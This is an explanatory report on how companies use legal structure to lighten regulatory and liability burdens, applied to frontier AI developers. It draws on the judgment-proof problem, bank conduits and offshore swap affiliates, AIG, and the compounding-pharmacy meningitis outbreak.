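# Regulatory arbitrage through organizational structure in frontier AI development

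## How legal form changes who is regulated and who pays

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging an activity so that it falls under lighter rules while its substance and risk stay much the same. In frontier AI development, the training and release of the most capable general-purpose models, one way to do this is through the choice of legal form. Legal form means the kind of legal person that carries on an activity and its ties of ownership and contract to others. A model cannot owe a duty or pay damages, so lawmakers and courts have to assign these obligations to a legal person, usually a company. Which company that is, and how much money it has, depends on how founders, investors and lawyers set up the organization.

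AI developers have chosen an unusual range of legal forms. OpenAI has gone from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company to a public benefit corporation. Other developers are subsidiaries of large technology groups, or start-ups in which such groups hold minority stakes. Many of these arrangements have ordinary commercial reasons, but a structure can lighten a developer's legal burden even if no one chose it for that purpose.

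### Arbitrage, evasion and ordinary planning

The idea of regulatory arbitrage comes from finance and tax. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) collects the main definitions, including law professor Victor Fleischer's, in which arbitrage exploits "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Fleischer's example is a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, even though Delaware corporate law would be best for controlling its managers. The business is the same in either place, but the owners accept a less suitable company law because the tax saving is worth more to them.

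Jurisdictional arbitrage depends on differences between countries or states. Facebook used it before the EU's data protection regulation took effect, when it changed its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users. Categorical arbitrage can happen within one country, if the law puts similar activities in different categories. Pollman's examples include Pandora, an internet radio service, which bought a terrestrial radio station and so could present itself as a mixed company that owed lower music royalties, though its listeners would have noticed no difference.

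Evasion, by contrast, breaks the law. The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders* gives its legal definition as a "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty". The most harmless tax planning is the kind the legislature intended. TaxWatch's *What is Tax Avoidance?* gives the example of the British ISA, an account in which people can invest £20,000 a year free of tax on the profits. The categories between these extremes overlap. A diagram in Tax Policy Associates' *What is tax avoidance?* (2024) shows five stages between normal planning and illegal evasion.

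The legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for conduct in this middle region. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) turns the idea into a working test for the EU AI Act. Conduct counts as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and is more advantageous than full compliance. The first condition rules out evasion, and the second rules out the ISA. In one of the paper's historical examples, seed producers facing EU rules on genetically modified crops used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to breed plants with similar qualities, which fell outside the legal definition.

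The test does not require proof of motive, so it can be applied to corporate structures, whose designers rarely publish their reasons. It is harder to apply when a law has more than one purpose. Yew and colleagues describe the AI Act as aiming both to protect people's health, safety and rights and to promote innovation, and a young company that uses a research exemption may serve the second aim while frustrating the first. Most of the conduct in their taxonomy is also hypothetical. They write that there is so far little documentation of companies behaving this way toward the AI Act, and they rely on precedents from other fields.

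A structure that complies with the letter of the law may still fail a legal challenge. Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that scholars should stop calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal" and should ask, among other things, whether the people behind a transaction reasonably believed it deserved the favorable treatment.

### Companies, owners and control

Legal form affects who is regulated and who pays because the law treats a company as a person separate from its owners. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, reduce a legal entity to two attributes: it can make contracts through designated managers, and it has its own pool of assets from which its creditors can collect. In an ordinary corporation, a shareholder's personal creditors cannot take the company's assets, and the company's creditors cannot take the shareholder's house or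 savings. The second protection is called limited liability, and it means that owners lose only what they invested when the company cannot pay its debts.

Legislatures have also set other rules for shareholder liability. From 1849 to 1931, shareholders in California corporations were personally liable for unpaid company debts in proportion to their holdings, so a 5% shareholder owed 5% of the shortfall. Shareholders of many American banks in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries could lose up to two or three times the par value of their shares.

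Since a company can own another company, limited liability also protects corporate parents. The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) restates the general American rule that a parent is not liable for the acts of its subsidiaries. In *Adams v Cape Industries plc*, the English Court of Appeal held that an English group could legitimately use a subsidiary to shield its other companies from injury claims. The case concerned victims of asbestos that the group had mined in South Africa and sold in the United States.

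Courts can hold a company's owners liable in two ways. The first, veil piercing, makes owners liable for the company's debts, usually because they abused the company or because it was a sham. The Digital Media Law Project's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* lists some of the signs courts look for: owners who siphon off assets or mix the company's accounts with their own, and a company with too little capital. The second holds a parent company liable for its own conduct. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court accepted that a parent could be directly liable for pollution if it had managed the operations that caused it. Later English cases, including *Chandler v Cape*, also allow people injured by a subsidiary to sue the parent for breaching its own duty of care.

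Control is the power to direct what an entity does. It can come from a majority of votes, a right to appoint directors, or a contract. Under limited liability, a parent may choose a subsidiary's whole board and still owe nothing when the subsidiary fails. Regulators often try to reconnect control and liability by counting affiliates together. A company's affiliates are the persons that control it, the persons it controls, and other companies under the same controller. Which companies qualify depends on the control test, the legal rule for when one entity counts as controlling another. An investor with 49% of the votes and a veto over the budget might count as controlling a company under one test but not under another.

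The legal forms that matter for AI differ in who owns them and who controls them:

- A business corporation has shareholders, who elect its directors and share its profits. A limited liability company gives its owners the same protection from its debts, with more freedom to arrange control by contract.
- A nonprofit corporation has no owners who can take out its profits. Its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose.
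- A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.
- A capped-profit company was OpenAI's own invention, in use from 2019 to 2025: investors' returns were limited and a nonprofit held control.
- A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, usually by owning most or all of its shares.
- A spinout is a separate company formed by people or technology leaving an existing organization. The old organization may keep shares in it or have no tie at all.

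Companies can also work closely together without either owning the other. An investor with a minority stake owns less than half of a company and often gains influence by contract as well. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. The start-up remains a separate legal person and keeps its existing debts.

### Three routes to a lighter burden

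Legal form can reduce what a developer owes in three ways. The most direct is to place the risk in an entity that cannot pay. Even if the safety rules apply in full and a court finds the entity liable for all the harm, victims can collect only what the entity owns.

A company may also avoid regulation by falling outside a definition or below a threshold. The EU AI Act puts the heaviest duties on the provider, the person who develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A group that puts research in one company and sales in another has to work out which of them fits that description. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations, and splitting the developer into two companies does not change that number if the model stays whole. A revenue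 threshold is easier to avoid this way, because each company has only part of the revenue. Some legislatures therefore count affiliates' revenue too, as California's did in SB 53, its law on frontier models.

The remaining route is to qualify for an exemption or a less strict regulator. The law plainly covers this kind of activity, but its duties are lifted because the work is research, the software is open-source, or a different agency oversees that type of business. Yew and colleagues cite Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under the scientific research exemption in the international whaling rules. The AI Act also exempts models and systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development.

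Many of the tactics Yew and colleagues describe are technical and need no change of legal form, such as training a small model to imitate a large one so that it stays under the computing threshold. But the motive they describe applies to changes of legal form too. They cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Developers therefore have a reason to look for lawful ways to avoid the rules. This argument probably holds better for small firms. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training is unlikely to reorganize to save €400,000, although it might do so to avoid delay, disclosure or a very large damages claim.

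### The judgment-proof problem

Damages claims can involve large sums. A legal person is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this affects behavior. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because they can't lose more than $30,000 in either case.

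Suppose an AI activity has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A company liable for the harm it causes has an expected payment equal to the probability of the accident times the smaller of the harm and its assets. For a subsidiary with $200 million in assets, that is $2 million a year. Suppose also that a precaution costing $20 million a year would halve the chance of the accident.

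| | Company with over $10 billion in assets | Subsidiary with $200 million in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment per year, no precaution | $100 million | $2 million |
| Yearly saving from the precaution | $50 million | $1 million |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net result of taking it | gain of $30 million | loss of $19 million |

The precaution costs $20 million and saves society $50 million a year, but the subsidiary's managers have a financial reason to refuse it. If a rich parent moves the activity into this subsidiary, the hazard doesn't change, but the group's expected liability drops from $100 million to $2 million. The people harmed, or whoever compensates them, bear the other $98 million.

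The distortion also affects whether the subsidiary undertakes the activity at all. If the activity earned $30 million a year, it would look very profitable to the subsidiary but cost society far more than it brought in. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Insurance alone does not solve this. In the AI example, a fair premium for full cover would be $100 million a year, and 98% of it would pay for losses the subsidiary would never bear. In Shavell's model, an injurer in this position who cares only about expected money buys no cover, and a risk-averse one buys it only above a certain level of assets.

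Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes proper care is not liable for the harm it causes. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. With the figures above, a strictly liable company needs $4 billion in assets before the precaution pays for itself. Under negligence, $2 billion is enough if the law requires the precaution as proper care, but the subsidiary has far less than either amount.

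This model gives the direction of an incentive but no estimate of how many companies follow it. It leaves out veil piercing, the parent's liability for its own acts, and damage to reputation. Hansmann and Kraakman consider criminal and reputational penalties poor substitutes for assets, particularly when a company has many shareholders who constantly change. A large enough disaster would exhaust any developer's assets, so a thinly capitalized subsidiary is not the only entity that can be judgment-proof. Legal form affects who pays when the group could cover a harm but the subsidiary could not. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examines two remedies for that gap and warns that both may keep some poorer parties out of activities they should be able to pursue.

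### Ordinary reasons for separate entities

Limited liability has uses besides avoiding liability to third parties, such as raising capital. *Limited liability and multinational enterprises* (2023) traces it to a nineteenth-century effort to stimulate the economy by encouraging people to invest widely in company shares. Few people would buy a small stake in a business if they could lose their homes over its debts.

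Hansmann and Kraakman explain why a single owner might also divide a business. In their example, a company runs both hotels and oil refineries, and a firm that supplies the hotels with linen can judge whether a hotel chain is sound but knows nothing about oil. If the hotels are a separate subsidiary, a disaster at the refinery does not stop them from paying the supplier, so the supplier can offer better terms. Lenders to large projects such as toll roads often insist on a separate company for the same reason. Dividing a business keeps failure in one part from spreading to the others, but smaller companies go bankrupt more easily, and a parent may be tempted to take assets out of a failing subsidiary before its creditors can collect.

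A developer's mission can also be a reason for its legal structure. Donors to a nonprofit know that no shareholder can take their money as profit, and a nonprofit that controls a company can let it sell shares while keeping some control over its purpose. Local law is a more ordinary reason, since a group that works in many countries may need a company in each to employ staff or hold permits. The AI Act requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative established there.

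These reasons are real, but the judgment-proof problem remains, because the same subsidiary can serve an honest commercial purpose and still leave its victims unpaid. The linen supplier chose to deal with the hotel company and can charge more or ask the parent company for a guarantee, but someone injured by the refinery had no chance to bargain.

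## Banks: off-balance-sheet vehicles and offshore swap subsidiaries

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks nearly always gave a guarantee to investors who lent to their off-balance-sheet vehicles. The vehicles therefore gave the banks little protection from losses, but they greatly reduced the capital that regulators required. After the crisis, US banks booked swaps through foreign subsidiaries and removed the parent's guarantee, because it would have brought those trades under the new US rules.

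### Commercial-paper conduits

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and lenders. It absorbs losses first, so regulators set a minimum. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the minimum was about 8% of risk-weighted assets, which count safer assets for less. A bank with $1 billion of ordinary corporate loans needed about $80 million of capital against them, but none if it sold the loans and the risk with them.

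A bank could use a conduit to move loans off its balance sheet while keeping their risk. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes a conduit as a vehicle that a sponsor, usually a large bank, sets up only to buy and hold financial assets. The assets typically ran for three to five years. To pay for them, the conduit sold asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt secured on the assets and mostly due within 30 days. When the paper came due, the conduit repaid it by selling new paper. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which wanted very safe investments, so the sponsor guaranteed repayment.

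The capital a bank had to hold depended on the type of guarantee it gave. US regulators treated a credit guarantee, under which the bank paid investors regardless of what the assets were worth, as equivalent to holding the loans itself. They required no capital for a liquidity guarantee, under which the bank paid only if the assets were not in default. Liquidity guarantees were supposed to leave investors with the risk of bad loans, but banks defined default by slow-moving measures such as the share of borrowers behind on payments, and the paper almost always matured before the assets met that definition. A worried investor could therefore refuse to renew and collect in full from the bank.

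Sponsors also used two weaker forms of guarantee:

| Guarantee | When the sponsor had to pay | Share of paper, January 2007 | Share in default by end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Whatever the assets were worth | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity | Unless the assets were in default | 61% | 0% |
| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit could first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 19% | 7.4% |
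| Structured investment vehicle | As for liquidity, but the vehicle also issued longer-term debt with no guarantee | 7% | 16.6% |

Regulators had a chance to close this gap after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debt in similar vehicles, collapsed in 2001. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, responded by changing the rules on when a company must consolidate another entity, that is, include its assets and debts in the company's own accounts. The usual test is whether the company holds most of the votes, but a bank can run a conduit by contract without holding them. Under the new standard, issued in 2003 as FIN 46, a bank generally had to consolidate a conduit unless it had sold the conduit's expected loss to someone else.

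In July 2004 the US banking agencies permanently allowed banks to leave consolidated conduit assets out of their risk-weighted assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies Issue Final Rule on Capital Requirements for Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs* (2004). Consolidation would otherwise have required banks to hold capital against those assets. Banks had to count only 10% of a liquidity guarantee that ran for a year or less. A bank therefore needed about $8 million of capital to guarantee $1 billion of a conduit's loans, compared with $80 million for the same loans on its own books.

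US banks also had to meet a simpler leverage test, which compared capital with total assets and did include consolidated conduits. They got around this test by selling "expected loss notes". Expected loss is the chance of default multiplied by the loss if it happens, and past default rates were so low that one industry estimate put the notes at 0.1% of conduit assets. By selling $1 million of notes, a bank could take a $1 billion conduit off its balance sheet while keeping nearly all the remaining risk. Citibank restructured two large conduits in this way, and less than $1 billion of its roughly $93 billion in conduit assets remained on its books.

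Acharya and colleagues tested whether banks set up conduits because of the capital rules. They collected Moody's reports on conduits from 2001 to 2009, which covered practically the whole market, and compared 126 large US and European banks over 2000–2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more liquidity-guaranteed paper. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio of equity to assets was associated with a fall in conduit exposure equal to about 10% of the bank's equity, compared with an average exposure of 25% of equity. The official capital ratio had no statistically significant relation to conduits. Acharya and colleagues partly expected this, because a bank that uses conduits to protect its official ratio will not look short of capital on that measure.

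This is a correlation, and banks short of equity might have wanted conduits for some other reason. The best check is to look at conduits with credit guarantees, which exposed a bank to nearly the same risk but saved it no capital. Acharya and colleagues found no relation between bank equity and the use of these conduits. They also report that banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators required the same capital for conduit assets as for a bank's own, sponsored no conduits. Moody's had openly described the advantage in 2003, when it wrote that a sponsor could finance its customers without "holding incremental regulatory capital".

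The business probably depended on the saving because its profits were so thin. Acharya and colleagues estimate, from the few banks that published their conduit revenue, that a conduit earned about 0.1% of its assets a year, or $1 million on $1 billion. Funding $80 million with equity instead of debt, at a premium of 5%, would have cost an extra $4 million a year.

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day the premium on overnight conduit paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and investors began refusing to renew. The amount outstanding in the US market fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. The banks had to honor their guarantees, and 97.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 did not default. The 2.5% default figure may be too high, because it includes closed conduits for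 which no statement was found that investors had been repaid.

The loss figures are much less certain. No one had published loss rates for conduit assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed rates of 5% and 15%. On those assumptions, sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, including $51.5 billion to $154.4 billion at commercial banks. Outside investors lost between $1.7 billion and $5.2 billion. Acharya and colleagues call the size of the losses "only suggestive". Their finding about who bore the losses is stronger because it rests on the record of repayment, and stock investors seem to have reached the same view. In the three days around August 9, a bank whose conduits equalled its equity returned 1.1 percentage points less than a bank with no conduits, after controls for size and funding. There was no such difference in the months before.

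The accounting board fixed its rule in June 2009, replacing the expected-loss calculation with a broader judgment about who had both the power to run a vehicle and a significant stake in its results. In January 2010 the banking agencies abolished the 2004 exclusion. They explained in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines* (2010) that they had assumed a bank could lose no more than its contracts required. During the crisis some banks had supported their vehicles without being obliged to, largely to protect their reputations.

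Banks objected that the change would make credit scarcer and put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. They asked the agencies to exempt conduits that financed ordinary business customers, which had a history of low losses. The agencies accepted that these conduits looked safer, but they found no reliable way to distinguish them from other conduits and gave banks only a delay and a phase-in. The agencies also reserved the power to treat a vehicle as consolidated for capital purposes, even if the accounting rules left it out, when a bank's actual risk was greater than its capital reflected.

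International rules changed as well. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Enhancements to the Basel II framework* (2009) raised the share of a short-term liquidity guarantee that banks had to count under the standardised method from 20% to 50%. It also ended a practice from the crisis in which banks bought their own conduits' paper and held little capital against it because of a high credit rating that rested largely on the bank's own guarantee.

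### Swaps without a parent's guarantee

A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as fixed interest for variable interest. Before the crisis, US regulators had left most swaps alone. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required dealers to report them and to trade the most common kinds on open electronic platforms, among other duties. The act exempted swap activities abroad unless they had a "direct and significant" connection with US commerce, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, had to decide what that meant.

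*U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, a Reuters investigation (Levinson, 2015), reports that the banks first proposed that the rules cover their foreign branches, which are part of the bank itself, but not their foreign affiliates, which are separate companies. The CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, refused. He preferred a test based on whether a US parent guaranteed the affiliate's trades. Virtually all swap contracts had such a guarantee at the time, so the test seemed to cover everything.

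The CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement* (2013), which took effect that July, covered trades with guaranteed affiliates and with "conduit affiliates", companies that passed their swap risk back to a US group member. Affiliates without a guarantee had fewer rules to follow, as Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street Argues Against Regulatory Reach Overseas* (2014) explains. Levinson reports that a footnote in the final text counted only explicit promises of support as guarantees, and that the banks concluded they could avoid the rules by deleting the promise.

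They could do this without moving clients or traders. A derivatives lawyer whom Levinson interviewed estimated that the five largest US dealers had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014. Goldman Sachs had already asked clients in 2012 for standing permission to move their swaps between its affiliates around the world. Bank of America told clients that from November 2014 it would book all swaps in euros and sterling through its London affiliate. US banks' recorded monthly volume of euro interest rate swaps with other dealers fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. Much of this fall was due to relabeling, because the banks were trading as actively as before but the data now counted their London affiliates as European.

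Later research supports the journalists' account. *Unintended Consequences of the Global Derivatives Market Reform* (Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues, 2024) found that US banks moved up to 60% of their activity in privately traded derivatives abroad, particularly to countries with lighter rules, and that the costlier parts of the reform drove the move. In the working paper, Gandré and colleagues (2021) scored 18 countries and the European Union each quarter on how fully they had implemented the reform. They compared the scores with Federal Reserve data on the foreign subsidiaries of the five largest dealers from 2010 to 2019, using foreign exchange swaps, to which the reform did not fully apply, as a control. The share of interest rate swaps held abroad fell slightly after 2015, as other countries caught up with the United States in implementing the reform.

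By the end of 2015, the contracts in the five banks' foreign subsidiaries had a face value of more than $45 trillion. Face value is only the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, and the researchers could not see how far the contracts offset one another. The figures are good evidence that trading moved, but they do not measure how much a US parent stood to lose.

The main dispute is over whether the parent could still lose money. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a US industry lobby, argued in a private memo that removing guarantees reduced the risk to the US financial system and that regulators should encourage it. This is a fair legal point, because a client of the London affiliate no longer had a claim on New York. But banks had already made payments to support conduits when they did not have to. Clients' behavior is weak evidence that the parent could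 still lose money. A hedge fund's lawyer told Levinson that a client trading with an unguaranteed subsidiary should be compensated for the added risk, yet investors said that prices hardly changed. They may have expected the parent to step in, or they may have had no choice, since JP Morgan told one fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

The banks also had commercial reasons. Executives told Levinson that European trading platforms were shutting them out to avoid the CFTC's jurisdiction, and that foreign clients were threatening to leave. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, replied to the Reuters investigation in *Summer Reading* (2015). ISDA said that a trade with a US client had to follow Dodd-Frank wherever the bank booked it, so the argument concerned only non-US clients. Those clients already had rules at home and did not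 want a second set.

This explains well why the business moved and fits the research, since the costlier US rules became, the more a foreign client gained by avoiding them. It has less to do with the reason for the rules, because a London affiliate's losses can weaken its American parent wherever its clients are from. The duplication argument is strongest where the client's own country has equally strict rules, but Gandré and colleagues found that the banks favored countries with weaker rules. International agreement may not be the only answer, however. In *Designing Regulation for Mobile Financial Markets*, Beylin also finds that US banks moved much of their trading with other banks offshore, but disputes that effective regulation has to wait for countries to harmonize their laws.

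The CFTC asked the five banks for information in July 2014, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. In 2016 it tried a test based on consolidated accounts. Under its collateral rule, a foreign swap dealer whose results appeared in a US parent's consolidated accounts lost an exemption open to other foreign dealers, even if no one guaranteed its trades, so a bank could not keep the exemption by rewording its contracts. But the rule covered only the collateral for swaps that did not pass through a clearing house, and the dealer could often follow comparable foreign rules instead. In October 2016 the CFTC proposed using the same test for registering dealers, but it never adopted the proposal.

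In July 2020 the commission voted 3 to 2 to replace the conduit affiliate with the "significant risk subsidiary", a large foreign subsidiary of a large US company (Cleary Gottlieb, *CFTC Finalizes New Cross-Border Swap Rules*, 2020). Such a subsidiary had to register once its swap dealing passed the threshold for US firms, with or without a guarantee. A subsidiary did not count as one if its home country had comparable capital and collateral rules, or if the Federal Reserve supervised its parent's whole group (*Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Cross-Border Swap Rule*).

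The second exception covered all five banks that had removed their guarantees. The contract term still mattered for their affiliates, and the rule defined a guarantee narrowly, as "explicit recourse" to a US person. The rule also gave relief for swaps that foreign companies arranged or negotiated through staff in the United States, according to *CFTC Adopts New Cross-Border Rules for SDs and MSPs*. In a dissent published by the CFTC, one commissioner called the definition of a guarantee legalistic and warned that "global financial rescues are American".

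### AIG and consolidated supervision

The 2020 exception makes sense if the Federal Reserve's oversight of a group can substitute for the CFTC's oversight of one subsidiary. Consolidated supervision means overseeing a corporate group as one unit, including subsidiaries that no regulator oversees individually. The supervisor starts with the parent company, sets a capital requirement for the group's combined balance sheet, collects information on the subsidiaries, and monitors loans and guarantees among them.

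Regulators can miss a shortage of capital when they look at each company separately. Suppose shareholders put $8 billion into a parent, which uses the money to buy shares in a subsidiary. The parent's accounts show $8 billion of equity, and so do the subsidiary's. If both companies then borrow and make loans, two regulators may each see $8 billion available to absorb losses. Consolidated accounts cancel the parent's stake against the subsidiary's equity, leaving only $8 billion to support both businesses.

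American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, needed a government rescue even though it had a consolidated supervisor. AIG owned a savings bank, which made the parent a savings and loan holding company under federal law. The whole group was therefore supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly oversaw savings banks, or "thrifts". AIG's derivatives unit, which operated largely from London, sold credit default swaps, contracts that required it to pay if bonds or loans failed. In 2008 the group could not meet the resulting demands for cash, and the rescue came to $182 billion.

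Owning a small bank thus determined which agency supervised AIG's much larger derivatives business, whatever AIG's reasons for opening the bank. Dodd-Frank abolished the thrift agency and transferred its supervision of holding companies to the Federal Reserve. It also allowed a council of regulators to place other large financial groups under Federal Reserve supervision, even if they owned no bank.

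The Federal Reserve is better equipped than the thrift agency was to oversee a swap dealer, so the 2020 exception is easier to defend than AIG's arrangement. But group supervisors mostly check whether the group can survive its losses, and Dodd-Frank's trading rules were also meant to open the swap market to new dealers and lower its fees. A well-capitalized parent doesn't advance those goals if its London affiliate can keep trading in private.

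### Contract terms and economic exposure

Banks easily avoided these rules where coverage depended on a contract term. They defined default so that a liquidity guarantee was nearly as strong as a credit guarantee, and they took foreign affiliates outside most of the CFTC's rules by removing the parent's guarantee from swap contracts. In both cases the bank kept the same business and most of its profit. A test based on consolidated accounts costs more to escape, because the parent has to sell the subsidiary or give up control of it, and usually loses the earnings too.

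A rule based on economic exposure can still fail. FIN 46 was such a rule, and banks escaped it by selling notes worth about a thousandth of a conduit's assets. This worked because FIN 46 measured exposure by expected loss instead of the loss in a crisis, which was the exposure that mattered. Expected loss was tiny because it was calculated from years when few borrowers defaulted.

The banking agencies responded in 2010 by combining a broader accounting test with the power to override it. One commenter asked them to specify standards for using that power, but they adopted the power as proposed. Published standards would have given banks more terms to work around, but without them a bank cannot be sure in advance how much capital a new vehicle will need.

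## Drugs: compounding pharmacies and contract researchers

The rules for an American drug maker depended on whether it counted as a manufacturer or a pharmacy. The New England Compounding Center (NECC) held a Massachusetts pharmacy license while it shipped thousands of injections to clinics across the country. In 2012, some of those injections caused a deadly outbreak of fungal meningitis, an infection of the lining around the brain and spinal cord.

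### How a pharmacy avoided the manufacturers' rules

Compounding means mixing or altering ingredients to make a drug for a particular patient, such as a liquid version of a tablet for a child who cannot swallow pills. According to Carpenter (2023), in *Opportunities to Improve the Compounding Quality Act*, the compounded share of US prescriptions fell from 75% in 1930 to 4% in 1960. Factories took over the rest, and their owners came under much stricter federal law. A manufacturer must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. It must also follow "current good manufacturing practice", the federal standards for a plant's methods, equipment and controls. Carpenter cites an estimate of $1.1 billion for bringing one new drug to market, which no pharmacist could afford for a drug made for one patient.

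Congress dealt with this in 1997 by adding section 503A to the federal drug law. The section exempted compounded drugs from FDA approval, good manufacturing practice and the duty to carry adequate directions for use. The exemption applied only if a licensed pharmacist or physician made the drug for an "identified individual patient" with a prescription, according to govinfo's *Pharmacy compounding*. Pharmacies that obeyed local pharmacy law and dispensed on prescription also did not have to register with the FDA or show it their records.

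The records exemption was circular because a firm could withhold its prescriptions and shipping records from the FDA by claiming to fill individual prescriptions, and the FDA needed those records to check the claim. GAO's *Drug Compounding* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the FDA needed 11 warrants to inspect compounders from 2002 to 2012, nearly half of all the administrative warrants it obtained in those years.

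Court rulings added to the confusion. Section 503A had also banned pharmacies from advertising compounded drugs, and in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down that ban on free-speech grounds without deciding whether the rest of the section was still valid. One federal appeals court held that the whole section was void, and another held that the rest was valid. The FDA therefore followed its own guidance in one group of states, section 503A in another, and a mixture of the two everywhere else, including Massachusetts.

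*The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2012), a House Energy and Commerce Committee staff memo based on the regulators' files, is the main record of what this meant for NECC. FDA inspectors first visited in April 2002, after patients reacted badly to one of the firm's steroid injections. NECC's co-owner, Barry Cadden, gave them some documents on the first day, but on the second he refused to provide more and challenged their authority to be there. Inspectors returned that October because two hospital patients had developed meningitis-like symptoms after injections of another NECC steroid, methylprednisolone acetate. By then the firm had roughly doubled its space, and Cadden planned to sell in all 50 states.

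In February 2003, FDA and Massachusetts officials met to decide whether NECC was "a manufacturer or a compounder". They decided it was a compounder and left enforcement to the state. The FDA's lead investigator and her supervisor still recommended that the firm stop production until it could make its drugs dependably, and that the FDA seek an injunction if the state would not act. Three months later, Cadden told the FDA that its manufacturing standards did not apply to NECC "since we are a compounding pharmacy, not a manufacturer".

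Massachusetts could suspend or revoke a pharmacy's license but could not fine pharmacists. In 2004, its pharmacy board proposed a formal reprimand and three years of probation for NECC. NECC's lawyer objected that a reprimand would endanger the firm's licenses in 42 other states and could destroy the business. In 2006, the board accepted a one-year probation that never took effect. The FDA sent NECC a warning letter that December. NECC again disputed the FDA's jurisdiction, and the agency took almost two years to reply. The committee's staff found no further correspondence between NECC and the FDA before the outbreak.

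Some other compounders had voluntarily registered with the FDA as manufacturers. The national association of pharmacy boards told GAO that certain states had stopped overseeing these firms because they assumed the FDA was doing so. The FDA did not routinely inspect them either, because registration alone did not make them manufacturers.

### The 2012 outbreak

In September 2012, NECC recalled three lots of methylprednisolone acetate, from which it had shipped 17,676 doses to 23 states. More than 14,000 patients had already received an injection. Inspectors found that NECC had shipped two of the lots before receiving sterility test results, and had not acted on months of its own readings showing bacteria and mold in its clean rooms.

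The CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis and Other Infections* (2015) gives the final official count as 753 cases and 64 deaths in 20 states. The count is somewhat uncertain. McCotter, Smith and colleagues explain in *Update on Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Infections Associated with Contaminated Methylprednisolone Injections* that the last patient fell ill 26 months after an injection, perhaps from another cause. They also describe a follow-up study of 455 patients, of whom 35 died, 24 of them from infections linked to the outbreak.

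Inspectors also found that NECC had not been filling individual prescriptions. It shipped large batches for clinics' general use and accepted lists of patient names from them. This makes NECC a poor example of arbitrage in the strict sense, because much of its business broke the main condition of its exemption as well as state pharmacy rules. The license itself was lawful, and it mattered because it determined which regulator was in charge and how much the FDA could see.

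Legal doubt explains only part of the regulators' failure. Massachusetts could have revoked the license at any time. In *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak*, Hamburg (2013), then FDA commissioner, acknowledged that the agency could be more aggressive even with its limited authority. She also gave a practical reason for its caution. If the FDA treated a large compounder as a manufacturer, the firm would have to get approval for every drug it sold without individual prescriptions or stop selling it, and hospitals depended on these firms. A federal survey cited by GAO found that most hospitals using sterile compounded drugs bought some from outside pharmacies.

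### The 2013 law and voluntary registration

Congress responded in November 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act. It removed the invalid advertising ban, confirmed that the rest of section 503A applied nationwide, and added section 503B. The new section created the outsourcing facility, which may make sterile drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions. GAO's *Drug Compounding* (2016) compares the duties under the two sections, and the last column below adds those of an ordinary manufacturer.

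| | Pharmacy (503A) | Outsourcing facility (503B) | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription for a named patient | Required, though a pharmacy may make limited quantities in advance | Not required | Not required |
| FDA approval of each new drug | Exempt | Exempt | Required |
| Good manufacturing practice | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Registration with the FDA | Not required | Required | Required |
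| FDA inspection | Not routine, and records may be exempt | On a schedule based on risk | Yes |
| Reports of harm to patients | Not required | Required | Required |

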